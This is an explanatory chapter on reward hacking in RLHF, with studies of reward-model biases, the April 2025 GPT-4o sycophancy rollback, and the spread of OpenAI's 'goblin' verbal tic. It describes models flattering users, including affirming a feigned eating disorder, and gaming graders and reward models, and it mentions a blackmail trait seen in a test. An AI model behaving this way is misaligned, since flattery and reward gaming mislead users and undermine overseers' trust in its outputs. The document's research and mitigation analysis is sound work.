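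All five reward models showed a significant length bias. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the earlier bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

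The same researchers found that all five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in front, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. This preference penalises honesty about uncertainty when it would help the user.

### Whether the policy learns the quirk

The audit of Skywork-V2-8B and these measurements of length and hedging tested only the reward model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn the biases they found, because the text involved can be very different from anything the policy writes.

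A policy also learns only from replies it has sampled. None of the ordinary replies in the audit had triple spaces, so a policy might never discover the bonus for them. A third of the replies about conspiracy theories already praised vigilance, so that habit seems more likely to spread, although its bonus is smaller.

Policies often learn their reward model's quirks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lists length, formatting and surface cues such as emojis among the patterns policies exploit to raise their scores without real improvement.

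Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked such habits in more detail. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks. The first was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. The second was writing short stories, scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. Both reward models stayed frozen for 200 steps.

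The reward models' scores rose throughout training. On MindEval, an outside test of mental health conversations, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. On an outside test of creative writing, the score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

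Training produced about 100,000 replies per task. A habit found in one reply in a million would probably never have come up, but one found in a few replies per thousand would have come up hundreds of times. So a habit's rarity at the start of training is weak protection unless the habit is extremely rare.

Beginning a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot penalise this repetition, even if each score is fair. Such habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The reasoning comes before the reply and influences it, so training on the reply can change both.

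Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found that a policy did not pick up a known quirk of its reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against Skywork-V2-8B, the audited reward model, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. The reward model is biased against hedging, but training changed neither the policy's stated confidence nor its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. A quirk in a reward model is therefore a reason to check the policy for it, but the policy may not have it. Longer training, a weaker KL penalty or another starting policy might give a different result.

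### Correcting for length

Averaging several reward models does little about an artifact that they all share, so many repairs aim at one named feature. The simplest subtracts a charge for length. In the same experiment, Lamparth and colleagues repeated the training with the reward

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether the answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a company that relied on those would have thought the fix had worked.

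The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which the policy replaces one way of getting a high score with another. A length penalty discourages hedging. With $\lambda$ at 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for it. Some of the lost accuracy may simply come from shorter replies, which leave less room to work towards an answer.

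A subtler method fits a smooth curve to reward against length and subtracts the curve. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published version to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools replies to every prompt, so it combines some questions' need for longer answers with the reward model's preference for longer answers to the same question. Only this preference affects best-of-n sampling, which chooses among replies to one prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest models now preferred shorter replies, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On school mathematics, all five preferred longer replies after the correction, and one model's best-of-n accuracy dropped by 3.6 points.

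### Removing a direction from the reward model

Instead of adjusting the score, engineers can change what the scoring layer receives. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes its score, for padded and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one, that stands for verbosity. The repair subtracts the part of each new activation $h$ that lies along it:

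$$h'=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The score then depends only on what remains. This method needs few labelled examples and no retraining. It greatly reduced the length bias, both in the older model that scored padded answers higher and in the newer ones that scored them lower. It also made all five models score hedging more favourably when an answer was wrong. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

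The correction did little to reduce the bias towards flattery or the bias towards the writing style of particular language models. The researchers think such biases depend on context in a way that no single direction can capture. Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested the correction by using the corrected reward models to select replies. The quality of the replies improved for four of the five models and got worse for one.

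### Separating causes from companions

These repairs require someone to identify the artifact first. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model meant to avoid this requirement. An encoder splits the model's internal summary of a reply into two parts, only one of which is used to compute the score. A separate network is trained to predict the labellers' choices from the other part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. A decoder must also rebuild the original summary from both parts, which stops the encoder from discarding information.

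This should move features that don't predict the labels out of the score. It is less clear why it should remove a feature that does predict them, as length often does. The researchers tested such a case by planting an artifact, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", at the start of 80 per cent of the preferred replies and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair had the phrase, that reply was the preferred one 94 per cent of the time.

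They then tested the models on pairs where the phrase appeared at random. A standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of one trained on clean data, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower. CausalRM thus resisted a strongly predictive artifact, although a fixed phrase at the start of a reply is probably easier to isolate than length or tone.

Policies trained against CausalRM also improved. On the MATH set of competition problems, the starting model answered 53.3 per cent correctly. Training against a standard reward model lowered this to 50.1 per cent, while training against CausalRM raised it to 56.1. An earlier method, InfoRM, ranked pairs of mathematical answers almost as accurately as the standard model, yet the policy trained against it answered only 24.9 per cent correctly. CausalRM, however, ranked pairs of MATH answers slightly less accurately than the standard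 model, 58.4 per cent against 60.2, and was close to chance on SHP, a collection of human preferences.

### Scoring that follows the policy

A reward model cleaned of quirks before policy training can still go wrong as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, in which the reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with the text of each reply. After every policy update, a brief training step adjusts only the small layers that combine the two. This takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

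R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent, with Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy. Replies were about 8 per cent shorter than under ordinary training. Replacing the policy's activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4 per cent, so the activations do seem to carry useful information. But with a smaller policy, replies were still 31 per cent longer than before reinforcement learning.

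R2M updates the reward model without new human judgements, treating the replies that the model itself scored highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected examples. If the reward model overrates long replies, a padded one can become the preferred example, and the update may reinforce the error it was meant to correct.

### Testing repairs on the policy's own outputs

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can establish whether a repair removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or did harm, even if the testers know the true reward of every reply in the set. In the proof, the reward model, the repair and the test set stay the same, and changing only the starting policy changes the outcome. They recommend applying a repaired reward model to at least two starting policies and measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the results. None of the 30 published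 repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere.

Baldo and colleagues propose Dynalize, which looks for artifacts in the policy's outputs during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model checks every reply against the current penalties, and each one that applies subtracts half a point from the reply's score. A penalty lapses once the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

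In the counselling task, MindEval ended at 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them, while the creative writing score ended at 60.5 with them and 54.8 without. The policy trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits per counselling reply, and the policy trained with them showed fewer than two. The most common habits never disappeared completely. The "Okay" opening spread as it had before until a penalty targeted it, so the method catches a habit only after it has become noticeable.

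Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and adding penalties during training still improved the results.

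## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts don't warrant. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the problem seems to have come from how it combined them.

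### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and staff spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

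Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). But the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, which ChatGPT supplied.

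### OpenAI's early assessment of the cause

In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the fault to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It published the longer account on 2 May. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model.

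The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into the cereal café, and the model is equally likely to give a candid reply or a flattering one before reinforcement learning. The total reward is

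$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the thumbs signal. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.6 higher, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.9 higher. A second change, perhaps to memory, makes the flattery more personal, and the candid reply's lead on the primary signal shrinks to 0.2. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the exponential tilt gives these results:

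| Changes made | Weight on thumbs | Candid reply's lead in total reward | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.3 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Second change only | 0 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Both | 0.3 | −0.13 | 79% |

With either change alone, the candid reply still scores well above the flattering one. Engineers who tested the changes separately might have accepted both, especially if they had no measure of flattery.

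OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published neither the real weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Both accounts implicate user feedback without establishing how much the other changes contributed.

### Why the tests passed

Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It measures thumbs ratings, preferences between paired replies, and usage. These measures favour much the same behaviour as the new training signal did. In the illustration, making both changes raises the average thumbs score by about 0.7, so a test based on thumbs ratings would favour the flattering model.

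Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the real test, users also preferred the replies of the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, also looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had not yet made its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

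None of these tests covered personal advice well. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. A question such as whether to leave a partner has no answer key. The A/B test presumably included such conversations, but a thumbs-up reflects how the user felt about a reply at the time, and bad advice may do harm weeks later. OpenAI acknowledged that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and that people had used ChatGPT for it much less a year earlier.

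Only an informal check picked anything up. Experienced staff talk to each candidate model before launch, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says staff were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem, but in both, OpenAI launched the update because the user data were positive. It later said this was the wrong call.

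### A badly chosen target

The problem with the thumbs signal seems to be mostly that its labels reward the wrong thing. People press thumbs-up when they like a reply, and they may well like flattery.

The A/B test is the best evidence for this reading, because HH won with users who had no part in training it. If the policy had merely exploited a quirk in a model of user ratings, real users should have disliked its replies, and HH would probably have lost. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports the same reading with experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

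Public complaints began almost as soon as the update was out, which complicates this. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority with different tastes from the average tester. Or flattery may be pleasant at first and grating with repetition, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Under either explanation, the ratings could have measured short-term approval accurately and still been a poor guide to what people wanted.

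The policy may also have generalised badly. A user with a good business plan deserves encouragement, and a policy rewarded for giving it could start encouraging everyone. Determining whether undeserved praise was also rewarded directly would require the ratings, sorted by whether the praise was deserved.

### How much flattery preference training adds

Researchers had linked flattery to human preferences well before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then fitted a model to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. They also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions,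 the model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a helpful correction 45 per cent of the time.

Best-of-n sampling against that reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against it increased some kinds. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, under the exponential tilt, agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. They took a set of questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced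 it on the others.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops the growth, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs of

$$\lambda=\beta\,\log\frac{\text{average } e^{r/\beta} \text{ among agreeing replies}}{\text{average } e^{r/\beta} \text{ among correcting replies}}$$

or zero if this is negative. In the café illustration with both changes, $\lambda$ is 0.13, which cancels the flattering reply's lead and returns its share to 50 per cent. In practice the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

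Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to human preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. Their experiment can't settle this, because it measured reward models and not the people whose preferences they were trained on. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be an especially risky reward signal, since they all come from the user who wrote the prompt.

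Human comparisons give this some support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets, and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this contrast is only suggestive.

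The same study found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points. This result is relevant to OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Two studies of open models trace much of the sycophancy to stages before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were already at least 92 per cent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised them in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

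Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours. Every model they tested deferred to claims in the question, even before fine-tuning. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before fine-tuning but appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then increased it in one model family and reduced it in another.

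These results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause. The models were small, and their developers used curated comparisons instead of live ratings from users. The studies also examine what causes a model's overall level of flattery, whereas OpenAI had to explain a sudden rise between two versions of one product. The results do suggest that removing a bad reward would still leave a good deal of flattery.

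### Whether flattery fell afterwards

That seems to have happened with the rollback. The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an even older version and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

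OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it had already promised to weight feedback heavily towards long-term satisfaction, the commitment that most directly addresses the choice of what to optimise.

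In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, whose training included a reward for low sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. These reductions are large, but a policy trained against a sycophancy grader may learn flattery that the grader misses, and a test with a similar grader would miss it too.

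OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to make its models more agreeable. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

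Later outside studies still find flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) pooled conversations with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 and found agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks, though the combined results don't show how much the newer model improved. In the Russian magazine TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study which found that nearly half of the known weaknesses it examined in language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

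Sycophancy on personal matters remains a problem for other companies too. In a May 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of the conversations about relationships it studied and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

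## How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A year after the flattery update, OpenAI traced a sillier fault, its models' new habit of putting goblins into metaphors, and published more of its evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality, then follows its spread into replies that never received that reward. The goblins did little harm, but they are easy to count, which makes it possible to track a rewarded habit from one setting to another.

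### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Increases like these can start from a very low base, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It thinks the habit may have begun earlier.

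The next big increase came with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that creature words were especially common in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a ChatGPT option with its own system prompt. The prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language and enjoys the world's strangeness.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 27 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's responses overall, and roughly 78 times as many as responses without that personality. Even so, a third of the mentions appeared in conversations where the user had not chosen Nerdy.

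OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly. That is fair, but the concentration alone doesn't show that a reward caused them, because a prompt that asks for whimsy would probably bring out more goblins even in a model that had never been rewarded for them.

### Tracing the words to a reward

OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to look for a reward that favoured the creature words. They compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not, because a fantasy story will have more goblins than an answer to a tax question and may get a different score for unrelated reasons. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

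That percentage measures how many datasets had a reward that favoured goblins, but not the size of the advantage, which determines how fast a habit grows. Under the exponential tilt with $\beta=0.1$, a score lead of 0.01 raises the odds of a reply by about 11 per cent, while a lead of 0.2 multiplies them by 7.4.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The audit of Skywork's reward model avoided this problem by rewriting replies to change one attribute at a time. Here, an engineer could replace each goblin with an equally playful image without a creature and score the reply again. If the score fell, that would mean the reward favoured creatures themselves, making the goblins an artifact. If the score stayed the same, that would mean the reward favoured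 playfulness, roughly as intended, and goblins became more common as a side effect. OpenAI leans towards the first explanation, saying it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but it doesn't report such a test.

The account also doesn't specify what kind of grader gave the reward. A reward model trained on human comparisons may have favoured goblins because the labellers enjoyed them or because it picked up an accidental association. A language model judging replies against a description of the personality may have treated a goblin as easy evidence of playfulness and strangeness. New comparisons might fix the reward model, while the language model would need better instructions.

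A single "little goblin" can be charming, as OpenAI says, and might deserve its score. The problem is repetition, as it was with the counselling policy's "Okay" openings.

### Replies that never received the reward

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs produced under the Nerdy prompt. To check whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, staff tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without it. They found that as mentions increased with the prompt, mentions without it increased by nearly the same proportion.

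The same proportional increase can produce very different absolute increases. Suppose goblins appear in 1 per cent of Nerdy replies and 0.01 per cent of ordinary ones, and both rates grow fivefold. Users will notice goblins in 5 per cent of Nerdy replies, but most would see nothing odd if they appeared in 0.05 per cent of ordinary ones, or one reply in 2,000.

The earlier example about preserving food relied on the strong assumption that training multiplies a habit's odds by the same factor on other inputs. For a rare word, the odds and the probability are almost the same, so the assumption predicts what OpenAI saw, which was equal proportional growth in Nerdy and ordinary replies. This isn't surprising for a neural network, because the same parameters produce both kinds of reply, and a reward that applies only to Nerdy replies doesn't penalize goblins in the others.

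This part of the failure is bad generalisation, whether or not the reward was faulty. Even a perfectly accurate score for a Nerdy reply gives no information about how to answer a user who chose another personality.

The parallel rise could also have come from a second reward, applied to every reply, that favoured creature words. The audit makes this less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out, but OpenAI published no figures for its other rewards. Training again from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such run. If goblins still became more common in ordinary replies, something else was causing at least part of the increase. OpenAI's conclusion that the habit transferred from Nerdy training is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is correlational.

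### Outputs that become training data

Transfer within one training run doesn't explain why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI points to the reuse of rollouts, the outputs a model produces during reinforcement learning, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The feedback loop goes like this:

1. The reward gives playful replies higher scores.
2. Some of those high-scoring replies happen to contain a goblin.
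3. Reinforcement learning makes similar replies more likely, so more rollouts contain goblins.
4. Engineers put some of the rollouts into a set of fine-tuning examples.
5. A model trained on those examples learns to imitate the goblins along with everything else. If it then goes through reinforcement learning, it starts with a higher rate of goblins than its predecessor did.

Removing the reward after step 4 doesn't stop the loop, because fine-tuning trains the model to copy every example, regardless of why it originally scored highly.

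Reuse could also spread a habit to ordinary replies much faster than transfer does. The invented rates above were 5 per cent for Nerdy replies and 0.05 per cent for ordinary ones. If a tenth of the reused rollouts came from Nerdy training, and the next model learned the whole mixture as its normal way of writing, its rate would be $0.1\times5+0.9\times0.05$, or about 0.55 per cent. That is eleven times the previous model's ordinary rate. Keeping the Nerdy prompt attached to the Nerdy examples should reduce this effect, though the parallel rise during training suggests that some of it would remain.

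OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of examples that contained these words, or how many of those came from Nerdy training, so outsiders can't tell how much the feedback loop contributed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that such a loop spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI says only that later training can spread a tic, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs.

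### Why retiring the personality did not cure GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The shares given earlier imply that mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent if every Nerdy response had been replaced by an ordinary one. But retiring a personality only removes a prompt and doesn't change the model's parameters, so ordinary replies still mention goblins. It also doesn't affect rollouts that engineers have already collected for the next model.

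GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet creature words increased again compared with GPT-5.4. The fine-tuning data are an obvious possible cause. The Nerdy reward may also have contributed if it was still part of GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was.

OpenAI employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. According to The Decoder, it bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted material for Codex's command-line version on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared in the prompt twice. The instruction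 can suppress the habit only where the prompt includes it, and OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the creatures back.

The more thorough fix was to remove the reward from training and filter creature words out of the data. Removing the reward stops that signal from favouring new mentions of goblins, but it is less certain how well the filtering works. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits that Google's Gemini model showed after supervised fine-tuning alone and that other models did not share: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

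Engels and Nanda compared Gemini's training with that of another model, Olmo, and traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts did not. Presumably the remaining examples were enough to pass the traits on, while the new teacher's answers taught something else. They could not identify which examples or features of the data were responsible.

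One of their hypotheses is that a filter misses mild versions of a trait, which then grow into obvious ones. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data because a model with the same starting parameters generated the data. If either applies to goblins, a company could delete every mention of goblins from its data and still pass on a tendency to mention whimsical creatures. The raccoons and pigeons suggest the habit was already too broad for a short list of words to cover.

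Still, filtering may work better on goblins, because a word is much easier to search for than a disposition to blackmail, and because the teacher had less influence on negative emotion than on the other two traits. OpenAI expected filtering to make goblins less common but gave no counts for a model trained entirely after the fix.

### How selection makes a trait more common

OpenAI showed which reward favoured the words but did not measure how much of the later increase that reward caused. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make this kind of measurement. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines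 and models. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, and think that identifying the pressure responsible would let developers treat the cause. They also hope that measurements will provide a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a separate and very simple equation, taken from population genetics. If $p$ is the share of replies that show a behaviour and $\bar A$ is the average advantage of those replies, meaning how far their reward exceeds the average for the same task, then each batch of training changes the share by

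$$\Delta p = k\,p\,\bar A$$

where $k$ is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose goblins appear in 0.1 per cent of replies and $k\bar A$ is 0.01. The first batch raises the share to just 0.101 per cent. After 160 batches it is about 0.5 per cent, and after 320 it is about 2.4 per cent. Growth of this kind is easy to miss early on, which fits OpenAI's remark that the habit crept in without moving any training metric. A behaviour whose share is exactly zero never grows, however much the reward would favour it.

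The same equation predicts how fast the reward rises. Multiplying each behaviour's change in share by its reward and adding up the results gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=k\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of replies to one task. (This requires measuring advantages in units of that standard deviation, as GRPO commonly does.) Reward climbs quickly while the replies still get very different scores, and stops climbing once they all score alike. After fitting the constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, better than predictions based only on the best score among several attempts by the starting model. This is good evidence about rewards, but weaker evidence about verbal tics, which can spread without changing a reward component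 much.

The equation accounts for the increase in goblins in the Nerdy replies, where the words already appeared at a low rate and replies containing them tended to score higher. It doesn't account for the increase in ordinary replies, because the Nerdy reward gave those no advantage, so $\bar A$ from that reward and the predicted change are both zero. The increase there must come from parameters shared with the Nerdy replies, from reused rollouts that raised $p$ before reinforcement learning began, or from some other reward.

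In principle, engineers could estimate $p$ and $\bar A$ for many words before training starts, but rare words require large samples. If a word appears in one reply per thousand, a sample of 300 replies has only a 26 per cent chance of containing it. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten replies with the word, enough to notice it but too few to estimate its advantage with much precision.

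## Training against fixed rubrics in medicine and science

OpenAI had to audit its rewards to find the one that favoured goblins. A rubric reward is easier to inspect because it starts as a written list of criteria. A language model acts as the grader, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

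Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader marks the answer as meeting it and 0 otherwise. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubric stayed the same throughout training, like a frozen reward model.

### How an answer can earn credit it doesn't deserve

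Suppose a user writes that they ate home-preserved beans yesterday and now have blurred vision, and asks what to do. They may have botulism, which can stop a person from breathing. A long answer explains how the bacteria grow in sealed jars and describes the treatment, but never tells the user to go to hospital now. The table shows an invented rubric and two graders' verdicts.

| Criterion | Weight | What the long answer contains | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
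|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 4 | A remark that serious cases may need hospital care | Met | Not met |
| Links botulism to both the beans and the blurred vision | 3 | A link to the beans only | Met | Not met |
| Explains that the antitoxin works best when given early | 2 | A mention of the antitoxin | Met | Not met |
| Uses headings | 1 | Five headings | Met | Met |

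The long answer gets 1.0 from the lenient grader and 0.1 from the strict one. Both graders give 0.7 to a two-sentence answer that says to go to an emergency department now because blurred vision after eating those beans could be botulism. A policy trained with the lenient grader would learn to write the long answer.

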